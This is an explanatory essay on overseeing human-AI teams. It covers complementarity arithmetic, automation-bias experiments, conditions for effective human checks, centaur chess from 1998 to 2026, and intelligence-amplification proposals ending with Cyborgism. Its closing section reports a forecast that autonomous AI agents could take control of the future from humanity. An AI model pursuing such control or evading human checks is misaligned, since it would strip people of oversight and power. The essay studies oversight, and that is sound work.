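# Oversight of human-AI teams that outperform either part alone

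## What a human-AI team is and how its oversight can be judged

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems producing a single result together. Examples include a radiologist reading a brain scan with detection software and a programmer directing several AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps of a task on their own. A team in which the person makes the final choices is called a centaur. The term comes from chess, which is still the standard example.

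Some human-AI teams do better than either the person or the AI would alone. People working with AI might therefore reach transformative capability, the ability to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, sooner than AI could by itself. The person may keep the team aligned, meaning that it pursues what the people it serves intend and value, or may only sign off on what the AI produces. A team can perform very well while the person in it checks almost nothing, so good results are not enough to tell which role the person is playing.

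### What the person contributes

A person can contribute skill at the task, catch errors and set goals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example of all three. Software examines head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist contributes skill by reading the scan, which would be useful even without the software, and catches an error by noticing that a highlighted region is a false alarm and overriding it. A governance committee can set goals by limiting the software to certain patient groups, and somebody has to set another by deciding how many needless interventions the hospital will accept to avoid one missed bleed.

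These contributions can vary independently. An excellent radiologist who trusts the software and is in a hurry will catch few of its errors. A patient who cannot read a scan may still be the right person to decide which risks to take. Better software makes the radiologist's skill less valuable and in time leaves fewer errors to catch, but it does not determine what the software should be used for. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) argues that judgments about whether a model's behaviour fits human intentions need grounding in people, particularly in unfamiliar situations where an AI cannot reliably determine what people want. But someone who sets a system's goals has little control over it if they can neither see what it does nor stop it.

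### Augmentation and complementarity

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards of success. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone, while complementarity, which the paper calls synergy, means that it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) expresses complementarity in terms of losses, such as error rates, as L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}. Teams achieve augmentation far more often than complementarity. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled experiments with generative AI and found that teams on average did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI.

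Measuring augmentation makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the task to the AI. Elsewhere the measure is of little use, because if the AI alone would have done better than the team, performance gives no reason to keep the person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) concludes that if AI alone consistently outperforms teams, there is little reason to keep people in most decision loops.

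That inference depends on how good the score is, and Ferrario and colleagues list several things the score omits. Complementarity is relative, so two poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together. Nobody can compute it until the correct answers are known, so it can't help a doctor at the bedside decide whom to believe. A gain in the total can hide a rise in errors for one group of patients. The measure also leaves out the time, training and attention the gain required.

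### The arithmetic of disagreement

In a simple example, a person and an AI each make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions. Both are right on 60, only the person is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and neither is right on 10. The person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree only on the 30 decisions where one is right and the other is wrong. A team that chooses between their answers can gain or lose only on those 30 decisions.

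Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) name these quantities in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The opportunity is the share of items on which the person is right and the AI is wrong, here 10%. The risk of override is the share on which the AI is right and the person is wrong, here 20%. The oracle ceiling is the accuracy a team would reach if it picked the right answer whenever either part had it, here 80% + 10% = 90%.

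The team starts with the 60 decisions that both get right. To beat the AI's 80, it must settle more than 20 of the 30 disagreements correctly, which is more than two thirds. In general, with opportunity Ω and risk of override R, the team must settle more than R / (Ω + R) of the disagreements correctly. Tossing a coin over each disagreement involves no judgment, but it would give the team 75 on average, which counts as augmentation because it is five points better than the person alone.

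Now let the AI improve to 95 while the person stays at 70.

| | AI at 80 | AI at 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 68 |
| Only the person right (opportunity) | 10 | 2 |
| Only the AI right (risk of override) | 20 | 27 |
| Neither right | 10 | 3 |
| Oracle ceiling | 90 | 97 |
| Disagreements | 30 | 29 |
| Rate the team must exceed to beat the AI | 20 in 30 (67%) | 27 in 29 (93%) |

The person has almost as many disagreements to settle as before, but the AI is now wrong in only two of them. A team that settles 27 of the 29 correctly, about 93%, only matches the AI alone.

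A team's total score also doesn't show how well the person catches the AI's errors. In the earlier example where the AI scores 80, suppose the person sees its answer before deciding. The person sides with the AI on 18 of the 20 disagreements where it is right and on 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. The team scores 60 + 18 + 2 = 80, where 60 is the number of items both would get right alone. The person scores ten points higher with the AI's help, but corrects only 2 of its 20 errors and would have got 10 of those items right alone. For this reason, Shi and colleagues report people's accuracy separately for the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong.

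In their own data, committees of three people scored 62.5% and the AI model Sonnet 65.3% on 3,957 items relevant to AI safety, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The opportunity was 12.7%, the risk of override 15.5% and the oracle ceiling 78.0%. By the formula above, a team would have beaten the model by choosing correctly in just over 55% of the cases where exactly one side was right. Xu and colleagues tested a model that scored about 19 points higher than people, and the opportunity was only 8.9%.

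The arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are in real decisions. With the AI at 95, a person who overrode it in every disagreement would correct 2 errors and introduce 27. That would still be worthwhile if each of the AI's errors did more than 13.5 times the harm of a needless override, as may happen when the error is irreversible and an override only delays an action. The ceiling also applies only to a team choosing between two existing answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a person and an AI exchanging information can arrive at an answer neither had proposed, so the ceiling is less relevant to open-ended work such as research or writing.

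### Human, cyborg and AI periods

*Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) describes the same progression for whole fields of work. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths and weaknesses, and teams outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI outperforms people, teams do about as well as AI alone, and the human contribution is negligible or negative. In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar placed alignment research and high-level organisational decisions in the human period; programming, visual art and trading in the cyborg period; and chess and go in the AI period. A field might pass through its cyborg period very quickly or skip it, and some fields might never reach an AI period.

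Kulveit and Hadshar think cyborg periods could be pivotal even if they are short, because people in teams have more power than people had before, and key decisions about deploying AI will probably be made then. People could use the extra power for coordination and alignment, or it could widen the inequality of power among them. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change the outcome. On this account, the team is more a stage on the way to powerful AI than a separate route to it.

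A comment under the post proposes a test to tell the periods apart. Give a project a budget of $1,000 and ask how best to divide it between human labour and AI. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, the best split includes both, and would still include both if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving one dollar to people would make the result worse. This test is better than comparing scores because it includes the cost of the person's time.

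Another commenter objects that a chess player with an engine can never be weaker than the engine, since the player can always make the move it suggests. The person replying agrees but still places chess in the AI period, because a player who just follows the engine contributes nothing, and extra computing power could probably make up for whatever the best human partners still add. According to the comment that proposes the budget test, listening to human advice makes a team perform worse if that advice is inferior in 99.9% of cases and nobody can reliably identify the other 0.1%.

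The AI gets 95 of the 100 decisions right, so a person who always copies it also scores 95 and lets all five of its errors through. To catch any of them, the person must sometimes override the AI, which is right in 27 of the 29 cases where they disagree. The objection therefore protects the team's score only by giving up the person's check on the AI. It also doesn't address goals. The commenter who proposed the budget test notes that people who supply preferences and feedback remain a valuable part of the system even in the AI period, if the AI is well aligned, but is unsure whether this arrangement belongs in the cyborg period or the AI period.

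### Automation bias

People also copy machines without deciding to. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, despite available evidence to the contrary. It leads to errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because no prompt came. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who misses a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows a clear departure from the flight plan. A pilot with nothing to check the autopilot against may be wrong but is not biased, because the definition requires contrary evidence. The paper calls the bias weak when the person never consults that evidence, and strong when the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. More information on the screen might help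 with the weak form but would do little for the strong one.

Jovchevski and colleagues date the seminal aviation study of the bias, by Kathleen Mosier and others, to 1992. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured how an automated aid affects people's vigilance. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick while pressing a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told the students who had the aid that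 it could fail, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong prompt for six others.

On the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave wrong prompts, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Overconfidence in the aid is a poor explanation, because the students guessed that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map missed more events and followed more wrong prompts. This is an example of responsibility diffusion, in which people check less or feel less answerable because they share a decision with other people or a machine. It recurs when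 people and machines decide together.

Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. By the standard of augmentation, the aid was a success. The aid was right on 88 events, so the team did about as well as the aid would have done alone. Unaided students caught 97% of the events that the aid missed, so people were able to do the checking, but they mostly stopped once they had the aid.

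The participants were students, but professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today reports simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that both novices and experts become complacent about automation, and that simple practice does not overcome this. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no benefit from adding a second crew member or from adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's prompts. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change errors of omission.

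### Monitoring what one no longer practises

The students in the simulator had just learned the task, whereas Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered what happens to operators' skills over years in process plants and on flight decks. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for faults and step in. Manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose faults both fade without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be effectively inexperienced when they have to take over. Taking over also requires more than ordinary skill, because something has already gone wrong with the process. Bainbridge adds that the first generation of monitors draws on skills it learned by doing the work by hand, which later generations will not have.

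Monitoring an automated system is hard in itself. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge calls the monitor's job in that case "an impossible task".

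The argument is strongest for fast processes with rare faults. It is weaker where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where the reviewer can take a week. Bainbridge also proposed remedies, including a period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and computers that make decisions using methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. All of these take time or reduce performance. The most successful automation may need the largest investment in training because its operators get the least practice.

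### What an effective check needs

An effective check is a human review that detects the machine's errors and can change the outcome. A nominal check exists on paper but rarely detects errors or changes outcomes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for the reviewer: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on the context. In practice, a reviewer needs access to the facts, competence, time, power to change the outcome, and a motive to use that power.

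Reviewers need access to facts beyond the machine's answer. Gaube and colleagues ask whether relevant cues reach the reviewer in time, including signs that the system is working outside its training conditions. Sterz and colleagues add that seeing the machine's answer first pulls the reviewer's judgment towards it, so reviewers may do better to form their own view beforehand. Reviewers also need the competence to notice a cue and interpret it correctly, which declines with loss of practice. A reviewer who has both the facts and the competence may still be unable to use them with only a few seconds per case.

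Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options" that give reviewers no real power, such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the organisation disregards by default. Motive can fail in less obvious ways. A manager who must both find the best job candidates and guard against unfair selection has two duties that may conflict. Requiring reviewers to file a report after each override is meant to make them accountable, but it can lead them to let a doubtful output pass.

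Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. An expert without authority cannot correct the errors they find, and an official with full authority still has to guess if they have no information. Sterz and colleagues conclude that a person without power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome, which makes it unfair to blame a reviewer whose check is only nominal. Gaube and colleagues also worry about people being held responsible without the means to prevent harm, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

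Whether an effective check also requires complementarity is in dispute. *Human-AI Complementarity* calls it a requirement for the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act demands. Gaube and colleagues treat it as the most demanding of three ways to reduce harm, after taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors. Theirs is the better account. A person who can halt a failing system reduces harm without being the better judge of ordinary cases, and when errors differ in cost, a reviewer can be worth having even if the team's accuracy is lower than the machine's. Performance and oversight therefore need separate evidence, and four questions cover both:

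1. Did the team beat both of its parts? The answer takes scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team on comparable tasks.
2. What did the person add? It may have been skill, the catching of errors, goals, or nothing that more computing power could not have replaced.
3. How often did the person catch the machine's errors? The share of errors corrected has to stand beside the number of right answers overturned.
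4. Who set the goals, and could that person stop the system?

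## Centaur chess, 1998 to 2026

Human-computer chess teams began competing in public in 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that computers were good at what people were bad at, and vice versa, so he proposed that they play as partners in a format he called Advanced Chess. He and Veselin Topalov played each other this way in León, Spain, in June 1998, each using a PC running an engine, a program that analyses positions and recommends moves.

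A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov attributes the draw to the engines catching both players' tactical blunders, which cancelled his own advantage in calculation. But engines did not make all players equal. The Independent reported that Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format a year later. Both sides had a computer in these matches, so the results don't show whether a team beats a computer playing alone.

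The Freestyle tournaments made that comparison possible. Eight took place on the Playchess server between 2005 and 2008. They were known as PAL/CSS after their sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and their organizer, the magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele. Anyone could enter, alone or in a group, with any programs and machines, and a computer could also play by itself.

### How ZackS won

About 50 teams played in the qualifier for the first tournament, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Titled players and two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer with up to 32 processors, joined at the main stage. Neither version of Hydra reached the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. One of the other two was a four-processor server playing alone, which lost to a grandmaster with a weaker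 machine.

The eighth was an anonymous team called ZackS, which had scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main stage, finishing first by a full point both times. Spectators suspected that Kasparov was behind it. In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a strong colleague, by 2.5–1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) then identified the team as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated just under 1400. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never score a point without help.

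Cramton and Stephen describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. At each move they picked a few candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They explored different lines separately, and when one of them found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge, and they tried to compensate for the horizon effect, in which an engine misses anything that happens beyond the depth it has searched.

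They also prepared openings at length. Dobrov surprised them in the first game of the final, so in the third they switched to a backup line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games between engines. After 16 moves they had more time on the clock than they had started with. Later in that game, almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but they played a queen move to hinder the only plan they thought made sense for Dobrov. They won, but the game is weak evidence that overruling the engines helped, since Stephen thought Dobrov's position might already have been lost several moves earlier.

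### Kasparov's conclusion about process

Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The tournament results support the claim about the computer alone fairly well. ZackS outscored both Hydras, and its 12.5 points from 15 games before the knockout rounds are hard to attribute to luck.

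The second half of the claim is less secure. One win and three draws decided the final, and the other three semi-finalists were all grandmasters with computers, so chess strength still mattered. No one varied the process while holding the rest constant. ZackS differed from its opponents in its machines, choice of engines and opening preparation as well as in how it divided the work. Cramton and Stephen were also "weak" only when they played unaided. They were unusually good at opening research and at knowing when to distrust an engine.

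Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) provide better evidence in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*. They compared the same players across conventional tournaments, centaur tournaments and tournaments in which engines that people had chosen and tuned played alone. Some people did persistently better than others with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well they played without them. That supports Kasparov's view that working with a machine is a separate skill. Results in the engine tournaments also depended on the people who had set up the engines, which complicates the idea of an engine playing "alone".

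Computers playing alone did come close in the later Freestyle events. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor machine finished first in the main stage of the sixth tournament, which had 112 participants, in June 2007. The machine came only sixth in the final. According to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, the winner was a team led by Vasik Rajlich, who had written the engine Rybka.

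### Regan's comparison with computers alone

Tournament standings depend on pairings and a handful of decisive games. Kenneth Regan looked at the quality of the moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* he compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 from computer-only events of the same years. Each performance covered at least 100 moves. A later engine, Stockfish 4, analysed the games and gave three measures of quality:

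- Move-matching is the percentage of moves that were the same as Stockfish's own choice.
- Raw error is the average amount, in pawns, by which Stockfish judged the move played to be worse than the best one.
- Scaled error is the same average with mistakes counted in proportion to the overall evaluation, because players give away more when one side is already ahead.

On move-matching, Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both measures of error, they took slightly less than half.

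The measures can give different rankings because move-matching doesn't account for the size of a mistake. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses half a pawn on each of the other 30, while a second matches on 60 and loses 0.3 of a pawn on each of the other 40. The first has the higher match rate but also the larger average error, 0.15 of a pawn per move against 0.12. Freestyle teams may have found the best move more often but made larger errors when they missed it, as one would expect if people occasionally misread an analysis or ran short of time.

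Thinking time may also have contributed. Regan traces the split to one series of computer matches, CEGT, whose programs made fewer serious errors than those in other computer events. The CEGT programs had 120 minutes for their first 40 moves, while Freestyle players had 70 to 110.

The study shows that the best Freestyle play was at least comparable with the best computer play of its time. It can't isolate the human contribution, because Regan had no games played by the same engines on the same hardware without a person. Many teams ran several engines at once, and a move chosen by several engines is more likely to match another engine's choice, with or without human judgment. The Freestyle data also covers whole tournaments, in which some entrants were computers playing alone. Regan did address the bias from analysing the games with Rybka, which many of the teams had also used, by repeating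 the work with an engine that had only an ancestor version when they played.

### Stronger engines

The economist Tyler Cowen presented Freestyle chess as a model for how people would work with machines in his book *Average Is Over*. By the time he wrote *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he thought the human contribution might be about to vanish. He listed four things a person could still do: steer the engine away from unpromising lines, ask for a deeper look where programs disagreed, manage the clock, and lay opening traps for a known opponent. All four take time, and some players on a computer chess forum thought that people no longer added anything in 90-minute games but still did with a day per move. Cowen noted that as engines improved, people had to look deeper to find a serious disagreement between programs and had less idea which one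 to believe when they found it.

A tournament the following year suggests the forum was slightly early. Nickel (2014) reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs led pure engines by 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. The time control was 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Centaurs had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, but this explains little of their lead. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, and at those rates they would still have scored about 54% with the colours balanced.

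Hardware explains more. In 30 of those games the centaurs faced a private engine running on some of the strongest machines in the field, and they scored exactly half, with four wins, 22 draws and four losses. All of their net wins came from the other 66 games. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White, so Nickel infers that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost disappeared if they gained nothing there.

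In the same tournament, Erdogan Günes, playing Black, missed a winning queen check because the engines rated it as a draw. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to start favouring the check, and Stockfish took three minutes. When somebody entered the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish took about half a minute to suggest the rook sacrifice that makes the attack work. A person could therefore have caught the error by directing the engine to that line. Günes's opponent had noticed the check using another engine, Komodo, while Günes was thinking. The tournament reports don't include figures on how often players caught such errors or overruled a move that was right.

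In 2017 an engine won a Freestyle event, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. Cowen conceded that man-machine chess was "a loser right now" in *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (Marginal Revolution, December 2018), written after new results from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing itself. He thought man-machine chess might return once there were several such programs and somebody had to judge between them.

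The essayist Gwern was harsher. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) summarized Gwern's view as a forecast that no useful human-machine combination would work for more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. The ten-year limit is avturchin's wording, whereas Gwern's quoted comment is about the past. Gwern wrote that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go, and that it would have been shorter in chess if researchers had not lost interest after Deep Blue. Gwern also called it irresponsible to offer centaurs as reassurance about jobs when engines were bound to keep improving.

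Counted from 2005, "barely a decade" is about right for games lasting a few hours, but there is much less evidence for ten years as a limit for every kind of work. One reader objected that games with a bounded set of moves and no hidden information are a poor guide to human endeavour in general. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess either. That is a fair criticism of them, but it adds no evidence for the forecast.

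### Draws in correspondence chess

The human contribution lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that he had prepared. People and engines had overlooked it because it first appears to lose a piece.

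Edwards says that neural-network engines ended this within about two years. In an early championship, Hans Berliner finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd championship with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game from that final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to induce a single pawn advance. He believed he could force the next one, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn.

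Wins have since become even rarer. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) told the federation in August 2026 that 54% of the games had finished, all as draws. The unfinished games could still produce a winner, since players with an advantage tend to play on while level games end early.

The draws are consistent with two explanations. The person may now add nothing and only relay the engines' moves, or people may still improve the play, but both sides are already so close to perfect that the improvement no longer changes results. Chess is probably a draw with best play, so two teams that avoid serious mistakes will draw even if one finds better moves throughout. The games were also between human-engine teams, as in León, so they don't compare a team with an engine alone.

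Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested by simulation whether a weaker human-like player has anything left to offer. Their team paired Maia, a program trained to imitate strong amateurs, with Leela, an engine that had learned only from playing itself. If the two agreed on a move, the team played it. If not, a "manager" chose between them. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one for a win and half for a draw. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, the average scores were:

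| Who chose the move | Score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager | up to 0.50 |
| Team with a network trained to recognise which partner to trust | 0.54 |
| Team with an oracle that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

At its deepest setting, the engine acting as manager would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but it helped the team little. It evaluated each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would. The trained network had never been taught chess and didn't see the proposed moves, yet it chose better because it had learned the two partners' strengths. This fits what Cramton and Stephen said about knowing their engines.

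Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions and left Maia as it was. With a moderate gap, both practical managers still did better than Leela alone. With the two larger gaps, neither did, although the oracle still found considerable gains. Maia still had useful moves to offer, but neither practical manager could pick them out. The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it knew how its opponent, Stockfish, would reply. Some of the moves it chose may have been better only against Stockfish.

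The simulation shows that a hidden human contribution is possible, but not that correspondence players are making one. Maia imitates a person choosing moves quickly, and Leela played without searching ahead, unlike the engines correspondence players use. A direct test would have the same engine play many games with and without a person, starting from unbalanced positions where small improvements can decide the result. Until someone runs that test, the claim that the person adds nothing is too strong. Whether the person adds nothing or a little hardly matters for the competition, though. If people's choices no longer affect results, chess is in what Kulveit and Hadshar call the AI period.

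### A goal fixed by the rules

Chess provides much weaker evidence about alignment than about performance, because nobody in the team has to decide what the engine should pursue. The rules define a win, and every finished game has a score. A player who trusts a bad engine soon starts losing, and the harm ends with the game. When people suspected ZackS of having outside help, Kasparov told ChessBase that it made no difference: "Only the moves they played count." That standard works in a tournament because the score settles whether the moves were good.

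Players made some choices about what to aim for. ZackS nearly always played to win rather than settle for a draw, and Edwards chose an opening that would leave room for long manoeuvres. Players also had full control, since they entered each move by hand and could refuse any recommendation. But they used that control only to overrule engines that had misjudged a position, and never had to notice that an engine was pursuing something other than the win they wanted.

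## The cyborgism proposal and other plans to amplify people

Unlike chess, most work has no rules that set a goal. Decades before centaur chess, researchers proposed using computers to amplify human thinking while the person decided its purpose. Some expected this to change the world as much as machine intelligence would, and later writers argued that it would also be safer.

### Licklider, Engelbart and Vinge

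In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed a few seconds to see what they showed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed giving this preparatory work to computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered.

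Licklider expected the partnership between people and machines to be temporary. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines would eventually do most thinking better. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider estimated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He thought those years should be the most creative in intellectual history. He was predicting what Kulveit and Hadshar later called a cyborg period.

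Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, imagined an architect designing a house at a screen. A computer redraws the site after each change, keeps lists and works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road on midsummer mornings, but the architect makes every design decision. Engelbart expected gains in human ability to compound. He wanted to pursue the quickest improvements first, starting with computer programming, and use the extra ability to find the next ones. He saw no particular reason why thinking should improve less than travel had since the days of horses and sailing boats.

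Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" on the understanding that nobody's native intelligence would rise. The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. This is a problem for oversight because the system can become far more capable while the person in it becomes no better at judging what it produces.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made the boldest claim for amplification in *Technological Singularity* (1993), arguing that it was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He recommended projects that included human-computer teams at chess tournaments, five years before Kasparov played that way in León. His comparison with pure AI has held up poorly, because he assumed that people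 would have to understand what they are before they could build machines with all the same qualities. Developers have since produced very capable models by training them on human text, without that understanding.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer, but reported that he had not. He was concerned that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and that evolution has left people with a deadly attitude to competition. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign. His worry applies even to a team that does exactly what its human member wants, because other people may have good reason to fear what that person wants.

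### Bostrom's path through networks and organizations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists networks and organizations as one of several paths to intelligence far above the human level. On this path, people gradually improve how they connect with one another and with machines. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, gives language, writing and printing as earlier steps. The end point is a collective superintelligence. Following Bostrom, the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines this as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

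This path has the advantage of already being under way. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, contrasts this gradual progress with the path to AI, which is less clear and may be discontinuous. Bostrom still thinks machines can go much further, because they have advantages that brains would not gain from linking people more closely. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same group, summarizes these advantages. Electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A digital mind need not fit inside a skull, and its owners can edit it, copy it and in some cases let the copies share memories.

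A collective also does best on tasks that divide into parts. In an example from the reading group's notes, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. In the discussion, one reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and attributed the fall to limited attention for absorbing new work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Better tools for sharing ideas would help much more if the first explanation is right, but the readers had no data to settle the question.

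In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, Bostrom points out that a society with greater collective intelligence, as he defines it, is not necessarily better off or even wiser. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* asks how far controlling an institution resembles aligning a powerful AI, and whether effective controls would have to limit the group's performance.

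Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. He fears that once AI agents seem to think better than people, managers will hand them decisions that require human values. He proposes putting people and agents into one large conversation, which he says could outperform every member while keeping human values "in the loop". Rosenberg has a commercial interest in this proposal because his company, Unanimous AI, sells Thinkscape, a platform for such conversations.

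The platform splits a large group into subgroups of about four to seven people, each with an AI agent that summarizes the discussion and presents its main points to other subgroups. Other agents can contribute facts. In one experiment that didn't use those other agents, groups of 35 people averaged an IQ score of 128, compared with 100 for the median member and 115 for a method that combined individual answers. In another, groups of 25 sports fans picked fantasy baseball teams over ten weeks with agents supplying statistics. They reached the 73rd percentile, while members playing individually averaged the 50th.

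The baseball result is evidence of augmentation, but it can't establish complementarity because Rosenberg gives no score for the AI alone. Without a score for the same groups minus the fact-supplying agents, it is also unclear what those agents added. None of these experiments tested whether the groups' decisions reflected human values better than an AI's would. The design also gives language models a good deal of influence, since they choose which arguments to pass between subgroups and how to word them.

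### The case against building agents

*Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) turns amplification into a strategy for AI safety. It proposes using language models to speed up alignment research while keeping a person in charge of the thinking. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a company that worked on alignment, coined the name. The proposal was partly a response to OpenAI's plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI systems, with people mostly overseeing them.

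Kees and Janus expected that powerful autonomous agents would eventually take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. They used "autonomous agent" to mean a system that deliberately chooses actions to achieve its goals with little human help. They hoped to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before such agents took control, without making that happen sooner.

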